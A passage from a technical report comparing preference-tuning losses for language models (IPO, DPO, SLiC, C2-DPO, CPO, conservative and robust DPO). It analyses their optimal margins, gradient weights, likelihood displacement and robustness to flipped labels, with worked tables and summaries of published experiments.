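This condition also describes the solution to a game in which two players each choose a language model. A player gains when people prefer its model's answers to the opponent's, and is penalised when its model moves away from the reference. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own model. A model that satisfies the condition is a best response to itself, so two copies of it form an equilibrium. In the cyclic example, with a uniform reference, the equilibrium model writes A, B and C equally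 often.

An earlier algorithm, Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD), also searched for such equilibria. Calandriello and colleagues proved that online IPO's expected update points in the same direction as that of self-play, a special case of Nash-MD in which the model competes with its current self. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* makes the broader claim that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD. In the general algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference. Drawing both of IPO's answers from that blend gives IPO-MD, which has the same end point as Nash-MD but uses different updates.

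Online DPO lacks this connection. When there are two possible answers, its solution matches the game's equilibrium only if people are split evenly between them.

Calandriello and colleagues also compared online versions of these methods on summarisation. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model for the labels and Google's PaLM 2 as the final judge. They trained each method three times and used 2,000 prompts for each comparison between two runs.

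| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% |
| Online DPO | 60.8% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% |

The difference from IPO-MD is within the variation between runs, but the other differences are larger. At small β, IPO and DPO performed similarly. As β grew, IPO's score fell much faster than DPO's, which fits the claim that β restrains IPO more strongly.

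These are small models from early 2024 on a single task. The online setting also gave both methods better information than most offline datasets contain, because the preference model supplied a probability for every pair and the loss weighted the two possible orders by that probability. The result is therefore only weak evidence about IPO on a fixed dataset with one label per pair.

### Summing or averaging log-probabilities

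Many developers meet IPO through TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, where a single setting selects it. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation, TRL's β matches the corresponding parameter in the IPO paper and defaults to 0.1, so the target for h is 5. The documentation does not specify whether the IPO loss sums or averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, a choice that has a large effect.

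The derivation uses a sum over tokens. Between two 300-token answers, a total gap of 5 requires a difference of only about 0.017 log units per token. If the code averages instead, the same β sets a target gap of 5 per token, or 1,500 in total. Training is unlikely to get near that, so the loss would keep pushing the answers apart, much as DPO does. With averaging, β would have to be 30 to restore a total gap of 5.

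Averaging is useful in practice because dividing by length keeps IPO's errors on a similar scale for short and long answers. The gradient of a squared loss grows with the distance from the target, and summed log-ratios can be large for long answers. If h reaches −45, IPO's gradient with respect to h is ten times as large as it was when h was 0. DPO's gradient weight can never exceed 1, so a few long pairs cannot dominate a batch to the same degree.

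However, averaging also changes what the model learns. The loss now sets the shift per token, so the total shift in an answer's log-probability grows with the answer's length. The optimum is no longer the reference model reweighted by e^(w(y)/β), and the shift in odds is no longer limited to e^(1/β).

*DPO important fixes*, a set of release notes for the TRL library, announced repairs to the IPO loss that led to consistent results. Earlier comparisons may have tested a faulty version of IPO. When reading any benchmark that includes IPO, it helps to know the software version and the range of β.

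Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 90 for reproducing the IPO paper. The paper's experiments were all on bandit problems, so these settings are for models with a handful of parameters. The learning rate is 10,000 times the library's default for DPO and would probably ruin a language model.

### What one target for every pair leaves out

IPO's target is a gap measured relative to the reference model, so reaching it does not guarantee that the trained model will prefer the chosen answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a model with zero IPO loss on that pair will still favour the rejected answer.

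In the worked example for DPO, the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 5. At β = 0.1 the IPO target is also 5, so a perfectly trained model would be equally likely to write either answer. At β = 0.2 the target is 2.5, and the model would still be about 12 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one.

A defender of IPO could reply that a penalty for leaving the reference is supposed to do this, and that a developer who wants the ranking to change should use a smaller β. But the same β applies to every pair, and the reference's preference between two answers can vary by tens of log units when the answers are long. A β small enough to correct the pairs that the reference ranks most strongly the wrong way would restrain the model only very loosely on the rest.

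IPO restrains only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, does not keep either answer's own probability near its reference value.

IPO can still move a language model's probability onto answers that never appear in the data. The proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the dataset's source covers every answer the reference model can produce, and this fails in practice because a preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three actions in which the data never include the third. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, but any amount of probability can move to the third without changing the loss.

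A more common objection is that IPO, like DPO, ignores the strength of a preference, since every pair has the same target.

The objection is weaker when a pair has several labels. If a share p of them favours answer A, the average IPO loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), where h is A's gap over the other answer. The average DPO loss is smallest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. At β = 0.1, the two values of h compare as follows:

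| Share of labels favouring A | Best h under IPO | Best h under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | infinite |

IPO therefore does respond to how divided people are, in proportion to the majority's lead. A network that treats similar pairs alike could produce some of this effect even when each pair has only one label, because conflicting labels on similar pairs would partly cancel. A preference model that outputs probabilities, as in online IPO, produces the effect directly. The table also shows that the same β restrains the model much more tightly in IPO than in DPO, so comparing the two at equal β is unfair.

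Overlapping comparisons can also separate large differences from small ones. In the bandit dataset where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, every pair has a target gap of 5 at β = 0.1, but the three targets can't all be met because the gap from a to c must equal the sum of the other two. Minimising the squared loss gives gaps of 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7, with the best and worst actions furthest apart.

Neither reply helps much when a pair is isolated and has a single label, and a vote share does not measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose GPT-4 scores one pair of answers 9 and 2 and another 7 and 6.5. After binarisation, IPO gives both pairs a target of 5. The loss can distinguish them only if it includes the scores themselves, which are the kind of information that REBEL puts into its regression target.

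## How far apart should two answers be pushed?

On a pair with a single label, the IPO loss is lowest at one fixed gap, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Other losses stop widening the gap once it reaches a set margin, require wider gaps for clearer wins, or use a different margin for every pair. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, expresses many of these losses as a function f(z) of the margin z = βh. The gradient weight, −f′(z), measures how hard a training step pushes the two answers apart. If the weight is negative, the step pulls them back together.

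| Loss | f(z) | Weight at z = −3 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1/2)² | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Tang and colleagues took the last three from research on classification. The Savage loss stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot be convex, although they describe the whole family that way. It gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. This helps when the label is mistaken, but when the label is right, it leaves the model's error mostly uncorrected.

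IPO's loss is also written as (z − 1)², but this report uses (z − 1/2)², as in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C2-DPO* that the target of 1/2 amounts to a soft label. IPO trains the model as if each chosen answer had a σ(1/2), or 62%, chance of being preferred.

Near the start of training, the smooth losses all resemble IPO. When h is small,

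f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

The middle term widens the gap, and the last term keeps the model near the reference. For DPO, this approximation is lowest at h = 2/β, four times IPO's target of 1/(2β). DPO at β = 0.4 therefore starts out much like IPO at β = 0.1, and the two differ only as the gap grows. The approximation doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which has no curvature at z = 0.

Tang and colleagues compared these losses on a summarisation task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of the true judge. They trained with each loss for 20,000 steps at many values of β. Quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference, and every loss reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence. The two squared losses peaked at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. When PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries instead, the losses again performed roughly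 equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. This evidence comes from one task and dates from early 2024, but it supports the earlier warning about comparing losses at equal β.

### Stopping at a margin

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), like IPO, addresses the endless pushing apart of two answers when their pair has only one label. *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives its loss as max(0, 1 − βh), so when β = 0.1, a pair stops contributing once the gap h reaches 10. If training on other pairs widens the gap beyond 10, SLiC leaves it there, whereas IPO would pull it back.

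The hinge handles divided opinion badly, though. Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favours answer A. Between z = −1 and z = 1 the average loss is 1 + z(1 − 2p), so any majority for A puts the minimum at z = 1. A pair that splits 51 to 49 therefore gets the same target as one that splits 99 to 1. DPO and IPO both set a smaller gap for the closer split.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of ten methods on UltraFeedback prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares answers with a baseline's, the length-corrected win rate was 13.5% before this training, 15.1% with SLiC, 20.4% with IPO and 25.1% with DPO. The methods differed far more than they did in Tang and colleagues' results. Differences in tuning and the supervised term in the original SLiC, which GPO leaves out, may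 each explain part of this.

### Clear wins and ties

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, try to account for how strongly one answer is preferred, which a bare label does not record. Their offset DPO subtracts a margin Δ from z, so the loss becomes −log σ(z − Δ) and the gradient weight becomes σ(Δ − z). The margin grows with the difference between the two answers' rewards. For summaries, they based the margin on scores that people gave on a rating scale.

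The discussion of IPO used two UltraFeedback-style pairs, one with scores of 9 and 2 and the other with scores of 7 and 6.5. If Δ is a quarter of the score difference (a made-up scale), the margins are 1.75 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second.

| Margin reached | Weight, scores 9 and 2 | Weight, scores 7 and 6.5 | Weight under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| z = 2 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
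| z = 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The pair with the clear win influences training for longer, but neither pair has a finite target, because the weight never reaches zero. The offset changes the relative weight of each pair and doesn't fix DPO's overconfidence in single labels. It also relies on the scores being right. If GPT-4 scores the worse answer far higher, offset DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO would.

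According to *AMaPO* (2025), which compares methods by their margins, α-DPO adapts the margin to each pair instead of using a single fixed setting.

Near-ties need different treatment, because DPO with an offset of zero is ordinary DPO, which still pushes two equally good answers apart with a weight of 0.5. A simple way to represent a tie is to include the pair in both orders, each with half the weight. The DPO and IPO losses are then both smallest at z = 0. With the hinge, the combined loss is flat between −1 and 1, so a small gap in either direction doesn't increase it.

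Researchers often discard ties. For their tests on TL;DR, Asadi and colleagues followed Amini and colleagues in keeping only pairs in which one summary scored higher. This avoids arbitrary labels, but it also discards evidence that neither answer should become more likely relative to the other.

Ties are also awkward to evaluate. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* counts a tie as correctly ranked if the model's probabilities for the two answers differ by less than 0.01. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, such as e^(−60), so nearly any model passes. The test is only meaningful if the log-probabilities are first divided by length.

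### When both answers become less likely

Like DPO and IPO, these other losses do not determine the individual probability of each answer. Asadi and colleagues show that, for any target gap, the solutions form a line that runs down to the point where both probabilities are zero.

Training often moves in that direction. When Asadi and colleagues tracked the sum of the two log-ratios during a DPO run, it fell steeply. They cite 14 other papers that report falling probabilities even for chosen answers, which is known as likelihood displacement. The theoretical analysis in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) covers IPO, SLiC and REBEL as well as DPO, so changing the target gap does not prevent the problem.

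Asadi and colleagues offer an explanation. In the RLHF goal, the KL penalty sums over every possible answer. They restrict that sum to the answers in the dataset and prove that this altered goal leads to exactly the same DPO loss. Under the altered goal, moving probability to an unseen answer costs nothing. If the best unseen answer has a reward d higher than some answer in the dataset, the optimal log-ratio of the dataset answer is

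−1 − d/β.

Even at d = 0, the answer keeps only 1/e (37%) of its reference probability. At β = 0.1, a chosen answer 0.3 below the best unseen one has a log-ratio of −4, and a rejected answer 0.7 below it has a log-ratio of −8. The gap is h = 4, the same as for log-ratios of +2 and −2. A dataset with two answers per prompt will rarely include the best possible answer, so the condition usually holds.

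The same loss also follows from the ordinary RLHF goal, which contains no such incentive, so the proof can't establish that the loss itself drives probabilities down. It does show that the loss does not favour the solution in which chosen answers keep their probability. The outcome of a real run depends on the network and the optimiser.

Falling probabilities may not always be harmful either. If a better answer than the chosen one exists, the model should move towards it. The danger is that the probability goes to worse answers instead, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody clearly knows which unseen answers gain probability. β still gives some protection in practice. When Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with DPO and sampled 32 answers per test prompt, larger values of β kept the model closer to the reference model.

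Their remedy, C2-DPO, adds a second term to the loss. Let a_w and a_l be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so that h = a_w − a_l. The main version adds

λ(a_w + a_l)²,

which is zero when one answer gains as much log-probability as the other loses. If the loss has a target for h, this term assigns half of the change to each answer. A second version holds the sum of the two raw probabilities constant, so the chosen answer can gain at most the probability that the reference gave to the rejected one.

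The correction is gentle. Asadi and colleagues set λ = 0.0002, so log-ratios of −6 and −10 give a penalty of about 0.05, compared with a DPO loss of 0.51 at β = 0.1. The penalty pushes both log-probabilities up about a sixth as strongly as DPO pushes them apart.

They trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with four versions of the constraint and ten random seeds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 200 held-out prompts and, on average, preferred all four versions to DPO. The log-ratio versions did best. C2-DPO also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model and on TL;DR summaries. These results suggest that the constraint improves on DPO in practice, although 200 prompts and one judge are limited evidence.

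Two other methods constrain the answers individually. DPOP adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cal-DPO pulls the chosen answer's implicit reward towards a fixed positive value and the rejected answer's towards a fixed negative one. According to the Cal-DPO paper, the same term can be added to IPO or SLiC.

### When the wrong order survives

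A model can reach its target gap and still be more likely to write the rejected answer. Let δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the model is more likely to write the chosen answer, and let δ_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The gap is h = δ − δ_ref, so if δ_ref is −8, reaching IPO's target of 5 only raises δ to −3.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues) measured how often this happens. A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which δ is at least zero. On a set of pairs that several people had labelled, four open models trained with DPO or RLHF had an accuracy of only 40–42%, or 53–54% with log-probabilities divided by length.

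They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share p of people prefer the chosen answer, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF is

δ = δ_ref + log(p/(1 − p))/β.

With β = 0.1, the order becomes correct once p exceeds 69% if δ_ref = −8, and the threshold rises to 88% if δ_ref = −20. Across a range of β, the median accuracy of such ideal models was 93–99% without the length correction. The reference model's bias therefore explains only a small part of the failure, which comes mostly from training that ends far from the optimum.

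Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. A model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βδ_ref). At β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.37 when δ_ref = −8, and to 0.007 when δ_ref = −50. The average loss can therefore fall a lot without changing how the model ranks any pair.

One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH to see whether training changes how models rank the two answers in practice. In the Pythia run, when validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs already in the right order. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer answers.

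All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect measure of quality, and Chen and colleagues themselves don't recommend using it as one. A longer answer usually has a lower probability however good it is, which probably explains how accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing. In their Pythia experiments, accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference model. As it moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Forcing every pair into the right order could therefore make the model's own answers worse.

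### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

Yang and colleagues argue that the wrong order undermines the derivation of DPO. In their view, DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one in every pair. This requires δ_ref > −Δr/β, where Δr is the true difference in reward. When this condition fails, they say, DPO maximises the advantage over the reference instead of absolute agreement with human preferences.

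They are right that DPO rewards a relative improvement. So its loss can fall while δ stays anywhere between δ_ref and zero, a region they call the undesirable solution space.

But the equivalence does not need their condition. Their own formula gives the RLHF optimum as δ = δ_ref + Δr/β. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the labels reflect the true preference probabilities, the DPO loss is smallest at βh = Δr, which gives the same δ, whether positive or negative. For δ_ref = −8, Δr = 0.5 and β = 0.1, both methods end at δ = −3. The Bradley–Terry model requires the chosen answer to have the higher reward, but the optimal model can still write that answer less often because it also depends on the reference. The formula Chen and colleagues prove for both methods likewise has no condition on which answer is more likely.

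Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also prefer the rejected answer, and regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The contrast between an "absolute" RLHF and a "relative" DPO therefore mostly disappears. When each pair has one label, the two methods do differ, but in the opposite direction, because DPO's exact minimum is an infinite gap, which would put every pair in the right order if training could reach it.

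Their claim that the gradient is small when δ_ref is very negative holds up better, but it needs a correction. At the start of training h = 0, so the weight is 0.5 for every pair, however wrong the reference is. The weight shrinks as the model approaches the correct order. By the time δ reaches zero, it is 0.31 if δ_ref was −8 and 0.007 if δ_ref was −50. Training will probably end before it corrects a pair with a δ_ref of −50, which fits the low rate of corrections in the Pythia run.

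### Margins that depend on the reference

To correct the order, Yang and colleagues subtract a margin m from z, as offset DPO does, but calculate it from the reference model. The loss is −log σ(z − m) and the gradient weight is σ(m − z). In their constrained preference optimisation (CPO),

m = γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)],

where γ sets the strength. They prove that a large enough γ puts every pair in the right order at the optimum.

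As written, this formula is hard to apply to whole answers. With reference log-probabilities of −60 and −55, the bracket is about 10²⁶, so a margin of 1 needs a γ of about 10⁻²⁶. If both answers were longer and their log-probabilities were 100 lower, the same γ would give a margin of about 10⁴³, and the weight on that pair would stay at 1 throughout training. A usable version must rescale the probabilities somehow, but the printed algorithm has no such step.

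A second version, E-CPOC, avoids the problem by working with log-probabilities. It sets a minimum value γ for δ and uses the margin

m = (β/τ) log(1 + e^(τ(γ − δ_ref))),

where τ controls how smoothly the margin switches on. With γ = τ = 1 and β = 0.1, a pair with δ_ref = −8 gets a margin of 0.9, which raises its starting weight from 0.50 to 0.71. A pair with δ_ref = 5 gets almost no margin, so its loss is close to ordinary DPO.

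On pairs that the reference ranks badly wrong, m is close to β(γ − δ_ref), so z − m is close to β(δ − γ). The reference cancels out of the loss for these pairs, which removes the pull meant to keep the model close to the reference.

In the Llama-3 comparison, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of conversational answers, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and their 90% confidence intervals don't quite overlap. CPO's interval overlaps with that of SimPO, which scored 30.0%. The main results don't include E-CPOC.

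E-CPOC's margin also responds to differences unrelated to quality, such as length. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and each token has an average log-probability of −1, then δ_ref is −250 and the margin is about 25. Training will push very hard to make the long answer as probable as the short one, even if the reference model's probabilities were already reasonable for answers of those lengths. δ_ref is also negative when an annotator picks the worse answer and the reference model gives the better one a higher probability, so E-CPOC gives the mistaken label a larger margin and more weight than DPO would.

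## How do conservative and robust DPO deal with flipped labels?

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both combine the DPO loss for a pair as labelled with the loss for the same pair with its labels swapped. cDPO adds the second loss, so it pushes the two answers apart less than DPO does, while rDPO subtracts it and pushes them apart more.

### Random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every pair's label has the same probability ε of being flipped, whatever the answers contain, and that ε is below one half. Their theory also assumes that the developer knows ε, but in practice they tune it.

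Rearranging the earlier flip formula for the share of labels that favour answer A, q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips therefore shrink the majority's lead but never reverse it. A 90% preference appears as 82% when ε = 0.1 and as 58% when ε = 0.4. With enough labels, DPO would still favour the right answer in every pair, though by too small a margin. When labels are scarce, a pair's only label may be wrong.

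### Conservative DPO

Let L(z) = −log σ(z), the DPO loss. The most direct way to allow for flips is to include them in the predicted probability of each label. If labels are flipped with probability ε, a recorded preference for y_w is either correct or a flipped preference for the other response, so its probability is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). Minimising the negative logarithm of this probability maximises the exact likelihood of the noisy labels.

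cDPO takes the logarithms first and the average second. Its loss is

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z),

which, by Jensen's inequality, is never smaller than the exact one. Chowdhury and colleagues credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper. The same formula comes from label smoothing, an older technique for training classifiers that replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.9. In PyTorch's code for the DPO loss, a parameter called label_smoothing plays the part of ε.

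A small identity makes the effect easier to see. Because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the reversed loss L(−z) equals L(z) + z, and the cDPO loss simplifies to

L(z) + εz.

This is ordinary DPO plus a constant force that narrows the margin. The gradient weight falls from σ(−z) to σ(−z) − ε, which reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, or

z = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The target is 2.2 at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at ε = 0.2 and 0.4 at ε = 0.4. When the gap exceeds the target, the weight is negative, so training narrows the gap. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite optimum, which it lacks under DPO.

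### How cDPO relates to IPO

IPO's target is fixed at z = ½, less than a quarter of cDPO's target at ε = 0.1. The two targets would be equal at an ε of about 0.38, which matches the 62% soft label that Asadi and colleagues derived for IPO.

The resemblance goes further than the target. For small z, the cDPO loss is approximately a constant plus

⅛(z − (2 − 4ε))².

At ε = 0.375, this is the IPO loss divided by eight. Using IPO is therefore much like training on the assumption that more than a third of the labels are wrong, although the argument for IPO had nothing to do with labelling errors.

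cDPO and IPO differ most on pairs far past their targets. cDPO's pull back towards the target never exceeds ε, so it brings extreme pairs back very slowly, while IPO's pull keeps growing with the distance from the target. At z = 10, the weight is −0.1 for cDPO with ε = 0.1 and −19 for IPO.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Their rDPO loss is

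[(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it works, take a pair whose true order gives the margin z. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is reversed, and z changes sign in both terms. Multiplying each case by its probability and adding them gives:

- a coefficient on L(z) of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1;
- a coefficient on L(−z) of [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 0.

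Only L(z) remains, so the loss is unbiased. The same construction works for any loss on a pair, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it gives robust versions of IPO, SLiC and the reward-model loss in RLHF.

The identity used for cDPO reduces the rDPO loss to

L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

rDPO's gradient weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The constant second term widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas the constant term in cDPO narrows it. At ε = 0.1, rDPO's constant is 0.125.

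That number is exactly what the flips take away. Suppose everyone agrees about 100 pairs, and the model has the same margin z in favour of the better answer in all of them. Let s = σ(−z). With clean labels, DPO's weights add up to 100s. If ten labels flip, those ten push the other way with a weight of 1 − s each, and the total is

90s − 10(1 − s) = 100s − 10.

rDPO adds 0.125 in the recorded direction of every label. Ninety of these are right and ten are wrong, for a net gain of 80 × 0.125 = 10, which restores the clean total. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from every label instead, which costs another 8 and leaves 100s − 18.

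rDPO does not identify any of the ten wrong labels. It pushes harder on them too, in the wrong direction, and relies on the correct majority to outweigh them.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% of labels are flipped. With many labels on this pair, or on pairs that the model treats alike, 82% of the labels favour A. Each loss has its minimum at a different predicted probability that A is preferred.

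| Loss | Learned preference for A | Margin z | Gap h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.82 | 1.52 | 15.2 |
| cDPO | 0.756 | 1.13 | 11.3 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |

DPO reproduces the labels, including the flipped ones. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) gives the minimum of a smoothed loss as q + ε − 2qε. This is the same as the flip formula, but cDPO applies it to labels that already contain flips. cDPO therefore gives the same result as DPO would if 18% of the labels were wrong.

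rDPO solves the flip formula backwards and gets (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.90. The exact noisy likelihood reaches the same answer because its predicted share of labels is 82% only when σ(z) = 0.90. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the exact likelihood and cDPO as biased, since neither has the clean DPO loss as its average. For the exact likelihood, that bias is in the value of the loss and not in the preference it leads to.

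cDPO's answer is the worst of the four, yet smoothing can still make sense when labels are scarce. Huang and colleagues analyse it as a trade between bias and variance. An unsmoothed gradient is right on average but depends heavily on which label a pair happened to get. At a smoothing rate of 0.5 the gradient no longer depends on the label, so it has no variance and no information either. They find that the rate with the smallest expected squared error is 2q(1 − q), which is zero for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an evenly split one. A single ε for the whole dataset cannot match this, and their own method varies the rate with the model's confidence.

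### When a pair has only one label

A large network can partly memorise individual labels, and when it does, the weight on each pair matters more than the average over many pairs. The weights at ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Loss | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 2.2 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| cDPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

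rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125. DPO's push at least fades, and its loss cannot go below zero. The rDPO loss has no lower limit. Minimising it on an isolated pair widens the gap forever at a nearly constant rate, which is the opposite of IPO's remedy. rDPO corrects for wrong labels and does nothing about the overconfidence in single labels that motivated IPO, except to make it worse.

rDPO has a different weakness in the left-hand column, where z = −3 and the model strongly disagrees with the label. It gives this pair its largest weight in the table, while the exact noisy likelihood gives it a weight of only 0.26 because a flipped label is now a likely explanation. The advantage of rDPO is that its loss stays convex in z. The exact likelihood's loss is not convex, so an early mistake by the model can persist because the labels that contradict it have little influence.

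### The error bound and what flips cost

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how far rDPO's reward can fall short of the best possible. In the most favourable case, the shortfall is of the order

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of trained parameters. κ is small when the reference model's answers cover the space of possible answers well. γ is a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope, and it shrinks quickly as margins grow.

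Setting ε = 0 gives the corresponding bound for DPO on clean data. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to cancel the factor 1/(1 − 2ε).

| Flip rate ε | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |

This follows from the flip formula, in which flips multiply the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε. A smaller lead needs a proportionally more precise estimate, and precision grows only with the square root of the number of labels.

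The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that labels flip at random at a single known rate. It also assumes that both answers in a pair come from the reference model, that this model's answers vary in every direction the features can represent, and that the sampled pairs show the same variety. The policy must be log-linear, which roughly means that training changes only the last layer of the network, and the parameters, features and rewards must be bounded. For a full neural network, the bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not shrink with more data.

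The data requirements in the table also come from comparing two upper bounds. They are a reasonable guide to how the amount of data needed grows with ε, but they do not prove that rDPO needs 25 times the data at ε = 0.4.

For a pair with margin z, random flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |z|/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4|z| at ε = 0.1 and 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues keep the variance finite by assuming bounded outputs, and therefore bounded margins. But the loss's constant push tends to enlarge the margins on pairs with a single label, so long training at a high ε could make the loss very noisy.

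### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

In the worked example, the true flip rate is 0.1 and 82% of the labels favour A. If the developer assumes a different rate, cDPO and rDPO learn the following preferences.

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.18 | 0.70 | 1 |

If the estimated flip rate ε is too low, rDPO's result falls between DPO's and the true preference. An estimate that is too high is more dangerous, because rDPO has no finite minimum once ε reaches the minority's share of the labels, here 18%. Even with clean labels, assuming ε = 0.1 would turn a 90% preference into certainty. cDPO degrades more gradually, and always towards weaker preferences.

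Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated a linear model with known parameters. When no labels were flipped, DPO's relative error was 0.162, compared with 0.311 for the exact noisy likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO, both of which assumed that some labels were wrong.

With 10–40% of labels flipped at random, DPO's average error was 0.632, against 0.406 for rDPO and 0.385 for the exact likelihood. But both DPO and rDPO had an error of 0.383 in the direction of the parameters. In a linear model, the direction determines which answer ranks higher, so rDPO improved the strength of the learned preferences but not their order. Lowering β might have a similar effect in a language model, since it also widens the gap h that a given preference produces.

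*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting ε between 0.05 and 0.2. That is lower than the 20–40% noise that Liang and colleagues cite, which is mostly disagreement between labellers. When labellers disagree, rDPO reduces the minority's share of the labels by the share it treats as mistakes.

### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from the IMDb website. GPT-2 Large, a small model for the time, had to continue the first 20 tokens of each review so that the result was positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO trained on clean labels reached a mean reward of 0.99.

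The second column below gives the margin at which each loss is smallest if 60% of the labels on similar pairs are correct.

| Method | Best margin z | Reward, 200 steps | Reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
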